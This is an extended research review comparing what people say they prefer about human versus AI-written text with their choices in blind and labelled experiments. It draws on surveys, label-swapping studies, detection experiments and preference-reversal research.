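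Another proposed explanation is that people object more when the stakes are high. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people resisted algorithms more in consequential decisions that require social trust than in low-stakes judgments of taste. The medical replies do not fit this well, because the penalty was small even though a message from a clinic matters more than a comic story about a bus. However, the patients were judging imagined messages, so their answers had no consequences. A fair test would vary the stakes while keeping the texts and labels the same, preferably with replies that patients had to rely on.

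Labels could affect choices through the reader's effort or the author's. Haverals and Martin's participants took 115.7 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them. This fits the idea that some people use the label in place of close reading, though they may also have found it easier to settle a close call once they had a reason to lean one way. Readers may also value the author's effort, and a model that produces a story in seconds seems to have put in none. If this were the whole explanation, presenting a story as a collaboration should soften the penalty for AI authorship, since a person did some of the work, but Berg and colleagues found that it did not reliably do so.

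Researchers also disagree about whether labels make readers think less of AI text or more of human text. Separate ratings of each text can settle this if some readers see no label. A pairwise choice can't, because every vote one text gains is a vote the other loses. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, found that naming the source raised ratings of advertisements professionals wrote alone, while ratings of the AI ones stayed about the same.

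The ratings in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* show the opposite pattern. Participants told a personal story and then rated, on a five-point scale, how much empathy they felt towards stories by other people and by ChatGPT. In one version, ChatGPT wrote a story to match the participant's own. In another, the researchers picked a match from stories ChatGPT had already written.

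| Source of the AI story | Human story, no label | Human story, labelled | AI story, no label | AI story, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to match the participant's story | 3.96 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 4.02 |
| Picked from a collection | 4.01 | 4.10 | 3.83 | 3.61 |

The label lowered empathy for the AI stories by 0.28 points in the first version and 0.22 in the second, while empathy for the human stories barely changed. The tailored AI stories had a clear lead without labels but no significant lead with them.

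The two results may differ because of what each text implies about its author. A personal story about a bereavement loses something if nobody was bereaved, but an advertisement for an air fryer is no less true because a model wrote it. The same idea would explain why the label hurts science fiction less than stories set in the present, and why readers can still prefer a kind AI reply, which need not claim any experience, after seeing the label. It does not explain why readers in Zhu and colleagues' study reacted so strongly to the label on a Wikipedia paragraph. None of these experiments was designed to test the idea, but researchers could easily do so by putting an AI label on two versions of a story, one in which the narrator claims to have lived through the events and one presented as fiction.

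### From experiments to ordinary reading

Experiments that swap authorship labels are good evidence that people judge a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. They are much weaker evidence of what will happen when a newspaper or publisher starts disclosing its use of AI. In most of these experiments, the label was one of very few things participants knew about the text. A newspaper reader also knows the paper, why they opened the article, and perhaps the journalist, and may never notice a line about AI at the bottom.

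Real disclosures also tend to say more than "AI-generated", for example that a reporter checked the text or that a model only shortened it. Readers of research abstracts favoured AI-edited versions when they knew the source, so describing a text as joint work can sometimes help. Berg and colleagues found that it often doesn't, at least in fiction.

People may keep reading a story even if an AI label makes them rate it lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the opening of the same story, labelled as human or as AI, and offered them the chance to pay or work to finish it. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in reading time or in how much money or work people would give to reach the end. Zhang and Gosline's participants, by contrast, offered more from an imaginary budget for advertisements they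 knew to be human-written. Abel and Johnson's participants had already started the story when they decided, whereas a bookshop customer sees the label first and may never open the book.

Average effects also poorly predict how a particular audience will respond. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Li and others in which disclosure lowered average ratings and made readers disagree more, because some became highly critical while others were unaffected. Akpinar and colleagues' own participants fell into three groups. One valued language models but insisted on disclosure, another was cautious about the models' abilities but saw a role for them, and the third was enthusiastic and less concerned about authors always disclosing. A publisher whose readers mostly belong to the third group could label all AI use with little drop in ratings.

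Disclosure may also change how people read texts that carry no label. In an experiment, the blind group usually has no reason to think about AI. But if most publishers labelled their AI-written text, readers might assume that a person wrote anything unlabelled. Unlabelled AI text would then get the benefit that swapped labels gave it in these experiments, and publishers that disclosed honestly would lose readers' goodwill to those that didn't. Readers who had been misled a few times might instead begin to suspect everything, including work by people who had never used a model. An experiment that lasts one session, with a label on every text or on none, can't show which of these would happen.

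## What people say they prefer and what the same people choose

Surveys show a strong and fairly stable preference for human-written text, while blind experiments often show a modest preference for AI-written text. Most of these surveys and experiments involved different people, so they can't show directly how many individuals say one thing and choose another. A few studies recorded both the participants' opinions and their reactions to actual texts. The group's opinions often seem to conflict with its reactions, but the published results rarely show whether each participant's opinion conflicted with their own reaction.

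### What the surveys ask

Ipsos has asked Americans since at least early 2023 whether they prefer humans or AI to create various kinds of content. In July 2025, 74 percent preferred online news from humans, up from 69 percent in February 2023, according to *Human Triumph* (McCormick, 2025). For marketing, the share rose from 60 to 64 percent. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the change for news would be slightly larger than chance usually produces, and the change for marketing slightly smaller. The preference for human work may have grown, but it's safer to conclude that it held steady while the models improved.

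The Ipsos question contrasts humans with AI, so someone whose favourite article was one that a journalist drafted and a model tidied up has no obvious answer. Ipsos asked about collaboration between humans and AI in a separate follow-up question.

A survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked about news that people and AI make together. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, on average across nine countries, 12 percent of people were very or somewhat comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 19 percent were comfortable if humans provided some oversight. People preferred human involvement in every country, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion.

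These figures measure comfort, and a reader can be comfortable with AI-written news but still prefer a journalist's. "Oversight" is also vague, since it could mean approving a model's article unchanged. The seven-point difference therefore shows how much a human check reassures people, but it is little evidence of how they would receive an article that a person had substantially rewritten.

The Pew Research Center asked Americans how they would react if they found out that AI was involved in seven things, including a political speech, a song and a news article. Reactions to all seven were more negative than positive, but many people expressed no opinion either way (Kennedy, 2025, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). A question that offers only humans or AI as answers can push these undecided people to take a side. Pew's question avoids this, but people who imagine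 finding out about AI afterwards may be reacting partly to the thought that somebody hid it from them.

### What people do with AI

Respondents to the Reuters survey also reported their own use of AI, which allows some comparison of attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In the past week, 38 percent had used generative AI to get information, up from 24 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2024. Only 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so at least 26 percent of respondents had used AI for information without being comfortable with such news.

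Someone can ask a chatbot how to fix a tap and still want a reporter to cover the council meeting without contradicting themselves. Of the people asked in the survey why they used AI, 64 percent mentioned faster or easier answers and only 21 percent mentioned more reliable information. For news, what people say roughly matches what they report doing. Across the six countries with earlier data, 12 percent were comfortable with AI-made news and 9 percent had used AI for news.

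People who prefer human-written text can act on that preference only if they know which text is human-written, and few are confident that they could tell. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 8 percent of Americans thought they could detect AI writing very well and 32 percent somewhat well, while 41 percent said not very well or not at all well. Confidence may be falling, since 33 percent said in an earlier YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, that they could always or usually tell text by a person from text by AI, and 25 percent said so in YouGov's *AI Usage* (April 2026).

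Labels would help readers identify text made with AI, but only 24 percent of people in the Reuters survey had seen content labelled that way. Many readers therefore have no reliable way to act on their stated preference.

### What separate samples can show

If a survey and an experiment cover similar populations, we can calculate the minimum share of people who say they prefer human text but choose AI text. For example, we can use the 74 percent of people who preferred human news in the Ipsos survey and the 55 percent of blind choices that went to AI news summaries in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

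If both figures described the same group, with each person choosing once, at least 29 percent of the group would have said "humans" and then picked the AI summary, because the two shares, 74 and 55 percent, add up to 129 percent. This overlap could be as high as 55 percent. It would be about 41 percent (0.74 × 0.55) if people's opinions had no connection with their choices.

The two groups were in fact quite different. Ipsos surveyed Americans in general in 2025, while Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to compare short summaries in 2024. The calculation shows only that the gap between the two results is too large to explain by assuming that those who say they prefer human text and those who pick AI text are different people.

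Even an accurate count of people whose choices differ from their stated preferences would overstate how many contradict themselves. Marta, the hypothetical reader from the first section, would be counted, although her tastes were consistent and she picked the better-written story. A single blind choice may also be due to chance. To find real contradictions, a researcher would have to ask people which text they expect to like better when they don't know the source, then give each person many pairs to judge.

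### Five labels on the same comments

For *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 American adults to judge comments on news stories under one of five conditions, and then to rank sources of text. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error of reasoning that can make a bad argument look convincing. In one of these, the commenter argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

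Each participant read 32 comments and rated how logical each one was on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 100. Four groups each saw a single label on every comment: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance. The fifth group saw no label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only one of the labels was true.

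The researchers also showed each article with a fallacious comment to some participants and with a sound one to others. Differences between the articles therefore can't explain the results:

| Label | Logic rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter | Overall evaluation of the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
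| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 | 3.11 |

Participants rated fallacious comments much higher under the first two labels. They rated sound comments about 3.84 on average, with no clear difference between labels. As a result, those who saw the human label rated sound comments only about half a point above fallacious ones, compared with about 1.4 points for those who saw no label.

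Participants who saw the AI label judged fallacies almost exactly as strictly as those who saw no label, but the human label raised a bad argument's rating by almost a full point. These readers seem to have been more lenient towards people rather than harsher on AI. Zhang and Gosline found similar favouritism towards human authors in their advertising experiment.

After rating the comments, but before learning who had really written them, participants ranked the possible sources. The two most preferred were "human" and "human with AI assistance", followed by the two labels that give AI the main role, and then no disclosure.

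The rankings agree well with how much the five groups trusted the commenter, so the experiment shows no gap between stated preferences and reactions to labelled text. People's preferences did conflict with how well they judged arguments. They gave their highest rankings to the two labels under which they were worst at spotting bad arguments, and their lowest to the condition in which they did at least as well as in any other. The groups with the two preferred labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, so they may have read less critically.

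These participants liked no disclosure least, and blind experiments put readers in that situation. This makes it harder to treat blind choices as the truest measure of preference.

Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the comments had been written. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that AI had the ideas and a person refined them. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the large difference in how participants treated fallacies under the two labels. A survey with a single option for text by "humans and AI together" would combine two kinds of co-written text that people regard quite differently.

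The two labels do not cover every arrangement, though. In the study of political paragraphs described earlier, some writers gave a model a list of their own reasons and had it write the text. A publisher could honestly use either label for that text, because the ideas came from a person and the wording from AI, but readers would apparently be much less critical of it under one label than under the other.

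Ninety participants did not correctly identify their label at the end. Excluding them did not change the results for fallacies or trust, but it made it uncertain whether "human with AI assistance" was rated higher overall than "AI with human assistance". The setting was also artificial, because participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and half the comments contained one, which is probably more than in real comment sections.

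The experiment can't show whether individuals acted on their own rankings, because each person ranked all the sources but judged comments under only one condition. Someone who ranked AI last might have trusted an AI-labelled commenter as much as a human one. Rating an argument as logical is also different from preferring to read it.

The researchers gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the labels made little difference to the models' ratings. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, labels swayed models far more than they swayed people. The results may differ because errors of logic are easier to point to than weaknesses of style, or because the models in this study are newer.

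### Scientists reading AI-edited papers

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* comes closer to comparing people's opinions with their own reactions to text. Its raters were twenty experts in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Overall, they rated model-revised passages as more understandable and more exciting than the human originals, but they also expressed negative attitudes towards language models.

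The researchers took 3,000 paragraphs from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions. To revise them realistically, they collected ten prompts that their colleagues and students used on their own writing, such as "Please polish the following text". GPT-3.5 revised each paragraph using one of these prompts, so the revised text was co-written, with a person drafting and a model editing. The experts rated clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement, and the researchers published ratings for 200 pairs.

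The revised passages had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary than the originals, but experts found them easier to understand overall. Factors besides plain words evidently make scientific prose seem clear, at least to people who already know the subject.

As a group, these scientists favoured the revised passages and also complained about AI, but each of them could still have been consistent. Twelve of the twenty might have no objection to AI and find the revised passages clearer, while the other eight dislike AI and find the originals clearer. Such a split is quite possible, because the scientists disagreed sharply about trustworthiness and authenticity. To rule it out, the researchers would have to compare each scientist's comments with that person's own ratings.

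The experts' comments were also about language models in general, so a scientist could find a paragraph clearer and still worry that colleagues will stop thinking for themselves or that every paper will sound the same. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so we can learn little from the ratings about how these experts would receive a current model's edits.

The same paper also examines how scientists' own writing changed, comparing 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. "Utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Many of the distinctive changes also appeared when GPT-3.5 revised the older paragraphs, which suggests that researchers in this field had started using models to write. However, the twenty raters did not write these papers, so this is another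 comparison between different samples, and the scientists who complain about AI prose may not be the ones who publish it.

### Choosing an advertisement and guessing its source

Some people choose a text even when they know AI wrote it. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had people choose between advertisements by AI and by human experts. They report that 29.4 percent of participants chose the AI ad even though they had correctly identified it as AI-generated.

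The first of their two studies, with 400 people, tested ads written for people high in one of two personality traits, openness (a taste for new ideas and experiences) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). People chose the AI ads 51.1 percent of the time, which is practically a tie.

The second study, with 800 people, tested ads based on four common methods of persuasion: citing an authority, pointing to what other people do, appealing to thought, and suggesting that a product is scarce. Participants chose the AI ads 59.1 percent of the time overall, 63.0 percent when the ads cited an authority, and 62.5 percent when they pointed to what other people do. If each method supplied a quarter of the choices, the average for the other two was about 55 percent. The ads combined images with words, and participants' reasons suggested that the AI ads matched the two better, so the writing alone can't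 explain the result.

Since 59.1 percent chose the AI ad and 29.4 percent chose it after recognising it, the remaining 30 percent or so chose it without recognising it. Meguellati and colleagues also report a "detection penalty" of 21.2 percentage points. If this is the difference in AI's win rate between the people who recognised the AI ad and those who didn't, the rest of the results follow by algebra:

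| | Chose the AI ad | Chose the human ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the AI ad | 29% | 29% | 58% |
| Did not recognise it | 30% | 12% | 42% |
| Total | 59% | 41% | 100% |

On this reading, people who recognised the AI ad chose it about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for people who didn't recognise it. Meguellati and colleagues emphasise that the AI ads still outperformed the human ones after the penalty for being recognised. But among people who recognised them, the AI ads led by less than one percentage point, so this group showed no clear preference for either ad.

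"Despite knowing" also overstates what participants knew, because nobody had told them the source and they had to guess. The table suggests that only about 58 percent guessed right, and if they had only two answers to choose from, about half would have been right by chance. Many of the people counted as knowing that an ad came from AI may have had only a hunch.

The 21-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of a label, either. Believing that an ad came from AI may have made people like it less, but disliking an ad may also have made them suspect AI. The same doubt applies to the low ratings that readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study gave to abstracts they believed a model had edited.

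*Too Good to Be Real?* provides stronger evidence that people choose text they recognise as less human. The AI answer looked less human in 93.3 percent of comparisons, and annotators preferred the AI answer in 60.4 percent. If both figures cover the same comparisons, annotators must have preferred the answer that looked less human in at least 53.7 percent of them.

Both studies show that the same person can recognise AI text and choose it, which might be surprising given what many people say in surveys. But neither study asked people beforehand whether they wanted humans to write their advertisements or answers, so neither shows that anyone went against a stated preference.

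### Helpful feedback and fair marks

Students can find AI feedback useful and still want a teacher to mark their work. *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* (Yildirim-Erbasli, Ilgun Dibek and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of a psychology course in which a ChatGPT-based program set and marked essay questions in four quizzes. Between 73 and 77 percent of the students found its feedback helpful for learning, but only 35 percent thought its marking was fair, and 92 percent preferred the instructor to mark their work.

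If the same students answered both questions, at least 65 percent of them must have found the AI's feedback helpful and still preferred to have the instructor mark their work. They held both views after reading several rounds of AI comments on their own work, so experience with useful AI text evidently doesn't always remove a preference for a human.

The two views are compatible, however, because a comment only has to help students improve, and they can ignore it if they think it is wrong. A mark has consequences, and students may want to be able to argue with the person who gave it. They were expressing a preference about who should make a decision, which is different from a preference about whose prose to read.

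Yildirim-Erbasli and colleagues found similar preferences in their own survey of 93 undergraduates. The students had ChatGPT mark a short answer and comment on it, then gave their reactions. They liked structured, moderately detailed AI feedback, particularly on grammar and organisation, but generally favoured human evaluation, especially for subjective tasks. They strongly preferred AI to support a human marker rather than replace one. This matches the high ranking of "human with AI assistance" in the fallacy experiment. However, 70 of the 93 students were psychology majors at one university, and they took part for course credit.

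### Rating a story and paying for it

In Abel and Johnson's experiment, labeling a story as AI-written lowered readers' opinion of it but did not detectably change how long they read or what they would give up to finish it.

Each of the 654 participants saw only one label, and the researchers compared the averages of the two groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that individual readers had a higher opinion of a human story than of an AI one but paid the same for both, although the result is sometimes interpreted that way.

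These averages don't show how many people's actions conflicted with their opinions. Some people might have refused to pay for an AI story while others paid extra out of curiosity, leaving the average unchanged. A small difference in payment could also have gone undetected.

This gap differs from the one between surveys and blind choices because Abel and Johnson's participants saw the label both when they rated the story and when they decided whether to continue. Not knowing the source therefore can't explain why their behaviour stayed the same. A person might think less of a story because a model wrote it and still want to know how it ends.

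The clearest evidence that the same people's choices differ from what they say comes from the email study described in the first section. People's rankings of what mattered to them poorly predicted the choices they had just made. But that study looked at when people want help with writing, and nobody has yet published an equally direct test of what they want to read.

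## Why stated and measured preferences disagree

Surveys and blind comparisons measure different things, so their results can disagree even if a reader's tastes never change. Readers also mistake AI text for human text, give unreliable accounts of what drives their choices, and judge texts differently side by side than one at a time. Some may tell a pollster whatever sounds best, since their answer has no consequences. Experiments with authorship labels directly support the first of these explanations. Much of the evidence for the others comes from emails, lotteries and shopping, so it is less certain how far they apply to reading.

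### A category and a pair of texts

A survey asks about a category, such as news by AI, and respondents have to imagine examples. A pairwise comparison asks about two particular texts. A simple model shows how one reader can favour humans in the survey and AI in the comparison:

P(choose AI) = logistic(q + b(h_AI − h_human))

Here q is the advantage of the AI text's wording, and b is the value the reader places on human authorship. The two h terms are the reader's estimates of the chance that a person wrote each text. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50 percent. The model is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra term for authorship.

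With q = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the model gives these results:

| Situation | h_AI | h_human | Sum | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pair, reader has no idea of the source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| True labels | 0 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 40% |
| Swapped labels | 1 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Survey, reader imagines equally good texts | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 31% |

In the survey, q is zero because the reader imagines no difference in quality, so only authorship matters. This reader would tell a pollster "human" 69 percent of the time and choose the AI text in 60 percent of blind pairs, and neither would be a mistake. Marta's example in the first section showed the same thing, but she always picked the text with the higher total. In this model, choices can vary from pair to pair, so researchers can fit it to real data.

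The results with true and swapped labels also allow a test of the model, because they determine q and b, which can then be used to predict the blind result. Haverals and Martin's figures give q = 0.19 and b = 0.28, so the model predicts that blind readers would choose AI 54.7 percent of the time, and they actually did so 55.3 percent of the time. For the rephrasing task in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, b is 0.69 and the prediction is similarly accurate.

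However, these label effects are too small to explain the surveys fully. If people imagined equally good texts, 57 percent would say they preferred humans at a b of 0.28, and 67 percent at a b of 0.69. In the Ipsos survey, 74 percent said so for online news. The studies used different people and tasks, so the figures need not match, but the shortfall suggests something else contributes. The simplest possibility is that people imagine AI text as worse than human text, which would make q negative in the survey.

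Stated preferences also depend on which subject people have in mind. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a study where people rated their preference for advice from AI or humans on ten topics, from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 62.87, a clear preference for humans. But technology and software scored 46.08, slightly in favour of AI, while dating and relationships produced the strongest preference for humans. When a survey asks about "advice" or "text" in general, each respondent decides which topics to think about.

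Researchers could test this explanation by asking one group of survey respondents to assume that the human and AI articles are equally good, and another to assume that the AI article is clearly better. If both groups favoured humans equally strongly, imagined quality could not explain the survey results. Researchers could also put the survey question to participants in a label-swapping experiment. If those who answered "human" were no more affected by the labels than the others, the survey answer would not reflect how much they value authorship when they read.

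### Mistaking AI text for human text

Readers in a blind comparison may choose AI text partly because they think a person wrote it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to tell AI text from human text. The researchers had GPT-4o continue Czech texts from many genres in the same style, then paired passages of about 100 words from its continuations with passages from the real ones. Each of 254 native speakers saw 17 pairs and said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after each pair, while the other group learned only their overall results at the end.

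Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, but in about 70 percent of pairs they found the AI passage easier. Participants who received no feedback identified the human passage 55.4 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human passage easier. These figures imply that they were right about 85 percent of the time in those pairs, but only about 43 percent of the time when they found the AI passage easier.

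Participants without feedback seem to have expected AI to write formal, static and tightly connected prose. When they were most confident, they were right less than half the time. Feedback raised accuracy to 65.1 percent and weakened the assumption that readable text was written by a human. Using AI more often in daily life made no clear difference, so ordinary experience with chatbots may not correct the mistake.

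Participants without feedback took the AI passage for human 44.6 percent of the time. With that figure for h_AI and 55.4 percent for h_human, the model predicts that the AI text wins 58 percent of blind comparisons, close to the 60 percent it wins when readers have no idea of the source. AI text therefore avoids most of the penalty of a true label when readers are poor at detecting it. Poor detection doesn't give it an added advantage, because these readers were still right slightly more often than wrong. But an AI text that is especially easy to read could benefit both from its wording and from being taken for human.

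The experiment did not measure which passage people preferred, and a reader can find a text easy to read but dull. Participants also answered the readability question just before guessing the author, which may have encouraged them to connect the two.

People who choose AI text can't always be mistaking it for human writing, because annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* often preferred the answer they thought was less human.

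To find out how much misidentification explains, researchers could train half of their readers to detect AI text by giving them feedback, then have everyone choose between new, unlabelled pairs. If the trained readers became better at detecting AI but chose it just as often, misidentification would not be the cause. In the model, raising accuracy from 55.4 to 65.1 percent lowers the AI win rate only from about 58 to 54 percent, so detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 2,700 independent choices in each group, or fewer if the training raised accuracy further.

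### What people can report about their choices

People may also give inaccurate survey answers because they don't know what drives their choices. A reader who nearly always picks the clearer text might sincerely believe that authorship matters more.

The email study described in the first section, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, provides some evidence of this. Participants ranked urgency first among four considerations, but their choices had a correlation of about zero with the email's urgency and about 0.6 with the effort of composing it.

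The paper calls this a "complete preference inversion", but the rankings were close, with an average rank of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Urgency may also have mattered more than its average effect on choices suggests. It could have made AI help more attractive for routine emails and less attractive for unfamiliar ones. These effects would cancel out in the average, but participants would still have been right to call urgency important. There was some sign of this pattern in their choices, though it was not statistically significant.

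Participants mentioned urgency in 20 percent of the explanations they gave after each choice and in 66 percent of their reflections at the end. Most of this increase could come from the length of the final reflections, which covered 2.8 themes on average, compared with about one in each earlier explanation. Longer answers alone would have raised the share to roughly 55 percent, so the increase is weak evidence that participants' memories changed quickly.

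Participants' rankings of the four considerations were of little help in predicting their choices. A rule that weighted the considerations by these rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for a rule that weighted all four equally. Even the best rule, which took its weights from people's behaviour, predicted only 61.3 percent correctly.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's descriptions of their preferences with their choices more directly. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions. For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the choices and another copy the instructions, then had both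 predict what that person would choose from 13 new pairs.

The copy given the participants' choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy given their written instructions was right 71 percent of the time. That difference is less than half a lottery out of 13, but a copy needed only two past choices to match the one given instructions. AI-written instructions worked about as well as the choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. They were also poor judges of their own explanations. When they picked which copy should act for them, they did not choose the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

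Some preferences about writing may be harder to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with a known measure of success, such as awards for stories, votes for jokes and conference acceptance for papers. They built three kinds of program to predict which texts succeeded. The first used only features that a computer could check, such as length. The second added criteria written in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, which a language model applied. The third also learned directly from the texts and their results, so it could use patterns that nobody had described.

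Written and checkable criteria together accounted for at least 85 percent of what could be predicted in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of criteria they had not yet found and concluded that these could not account for all of the remainder. They don't call the remainder tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but can't explain, because they could only rule out other explanations. The criteria were also found by algorithms, so the remainder doesn't show what readers could have said if asked.

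None of these three studies measures whether people prefer human or AI text. The email study is about when people want help, the lottery experiment is about money, and Spangher and colleagues studied which texts succeed. The studies make it plausible that readers misreport their reasons for choosing texts, but they can't show how often this happens or whether it makes people overstate their preference for human authors.

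*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares people's reactions to customer reviews and to AI summaries of reviews. The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other source. The researchers made some summaries and reviews positive and others negative, and measured how far the positive ones raised the ratings and the negative ones lowered them.

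Participants ranked the reviews as much more helpful than the summaries. But in 27.8 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had more effect on their intention to buy. They made the opposite error in only 4.8 percent of cases. Part of this imbalance is inevitable, because participants ranked the summary above the reviews only 15.6 percent of the time and so had few chances to overestimate it. They also had some insight into their reactions, since they tended to give higher rankings to sources that had influenced them more.

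The analysis was exploratory, and text can be helpful without influencing a decision. For example, a shopper may value reviews for their detail even if a negative summary has already put them off. Summaries had much more influence when they came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Someone who says they trust reviews more may therefore be reporting their opinion correctly without realising how much the summary at the top of the page affected them.

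Researchers could adapt the lottery experiment to reading. Each person would make many choices between texts with varying labels, then describe how much they cared about authorship, clarity and other qualities. The researchers would predict the person's next choices from the description and, separately, from the earlier choices. If both sets of predictions were equally accurate, poor self-knowledge could not explain much of the disagreement.

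### Reading side by side and reading alone

People's preferences can reverse depending on whether they see options together or separately. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. The reversal was statistically significant, although the difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary was not.

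Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on its condition, while people who see both can compare the number of entries and give it more weight.

He then used this idea to predict a reversal between two job candidates. One had written 70 programs in a computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 programs but had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries people offered:

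| How people saw the candidates | More experience, lower grades | Less experience, higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Separately | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee also asked people who saw only one candidate how clearly they could judge each quality. On a four-point scale, they rated grades 3.7 and programming experience 2.1, which supports his explanation.

The same thing could happen with text. Someone reading a single story may notice a clumsy sentence but find it hard to tell whether the plot is unusually inventive. A smooth but ordinary AI story might then get better ratings than a rougher, more original human story when different people read each one, but lose when the same people read both. The reverse could happen if the AI story's advantage is the one that is hard to judge without a comparison. To predict which way preferences would shift, researchers would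 need to know how easily readers can judge each quality, which they could measure as Hsee did.

Expert readers may depend less on side-by-side comparison. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about an admissions test can't tell whether a score of 590 is good until they learn that the average is 600. An editor who has read thousands of stories already has something like that average in mind. Reversals may therefore be larger among general readers than among experts, though this needs testing.

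A label could also affect readers differently when they compare two texts than when they read one. It could matter most with a single text, because readers may know at once how they feel about "written by AI" and have no other text's wording to consider. Or it could matter more in a pair, because seeing "AI" next to "human" could make authorship seem more important. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as made by AI and half as made by humans, and gave the AI-labelled images lower ratings. This shows that labels can matter when the same people see both kinds, at least for images. No group saw only one kind of label, so the experiment can't show whether the contrast increased the effect.

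Researchers could test whether reading texts side by side changes which one people prefer by giving some readers the AI text, some the human text and some both, with the same labels and rating scale. If the scale also changed, a reversal in preference would be hard to interpret. If the same text got higher ratings both ways, side-by-side reading would not explain the disagreement between stated and measured preferences for those texts.

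Whether readers judge texts alone or side by side probably explains more of the differences between experiments than of the gap between surveys and experiments, because survey respondents don't see any text.

### Answers without a cost

People can favour human writers in a survey without giving anything up. They may also say what they think will make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. Saying they support human writers may sound more admirable than admitting they enjoy a chatbot's stories.

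In Abel and Johnson's experiment, participants had to give up money or time to read the ending of a story. GPT-4 had written the story, but half of the participants believed it was by the author Jason Brown. Each person stated the most they would give up for the ending, either from a 50-cent bonus or in time spent copying text, up to six minutes. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone whose limit was at least that high gave up the drawn amount and read the ending. Participants had a reason to state their true limit, because a higher one risked giving up more than the ending was worth to them and a lower one risked missing it when they would have accepted the drawn amount.

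The average offers under the two labels differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Participants then said whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. About 62 percent said no, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5 percent said they would pay more for AI writing.

Among people who said they would pay more for human writing, those who saw the AI label rated the story about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw the human label. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money and work.

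This is the best evidence that cost matters, but other explanations remain. Participants stated their preference after reading, rating and bidding for the story, which could have affected their answer. Also, 64 percent of those who valued human writing more said they cared about writers' livelihoods. A few cents deducted from a study bonus would not obviously help a writer, so these people had little reason to pay extra.

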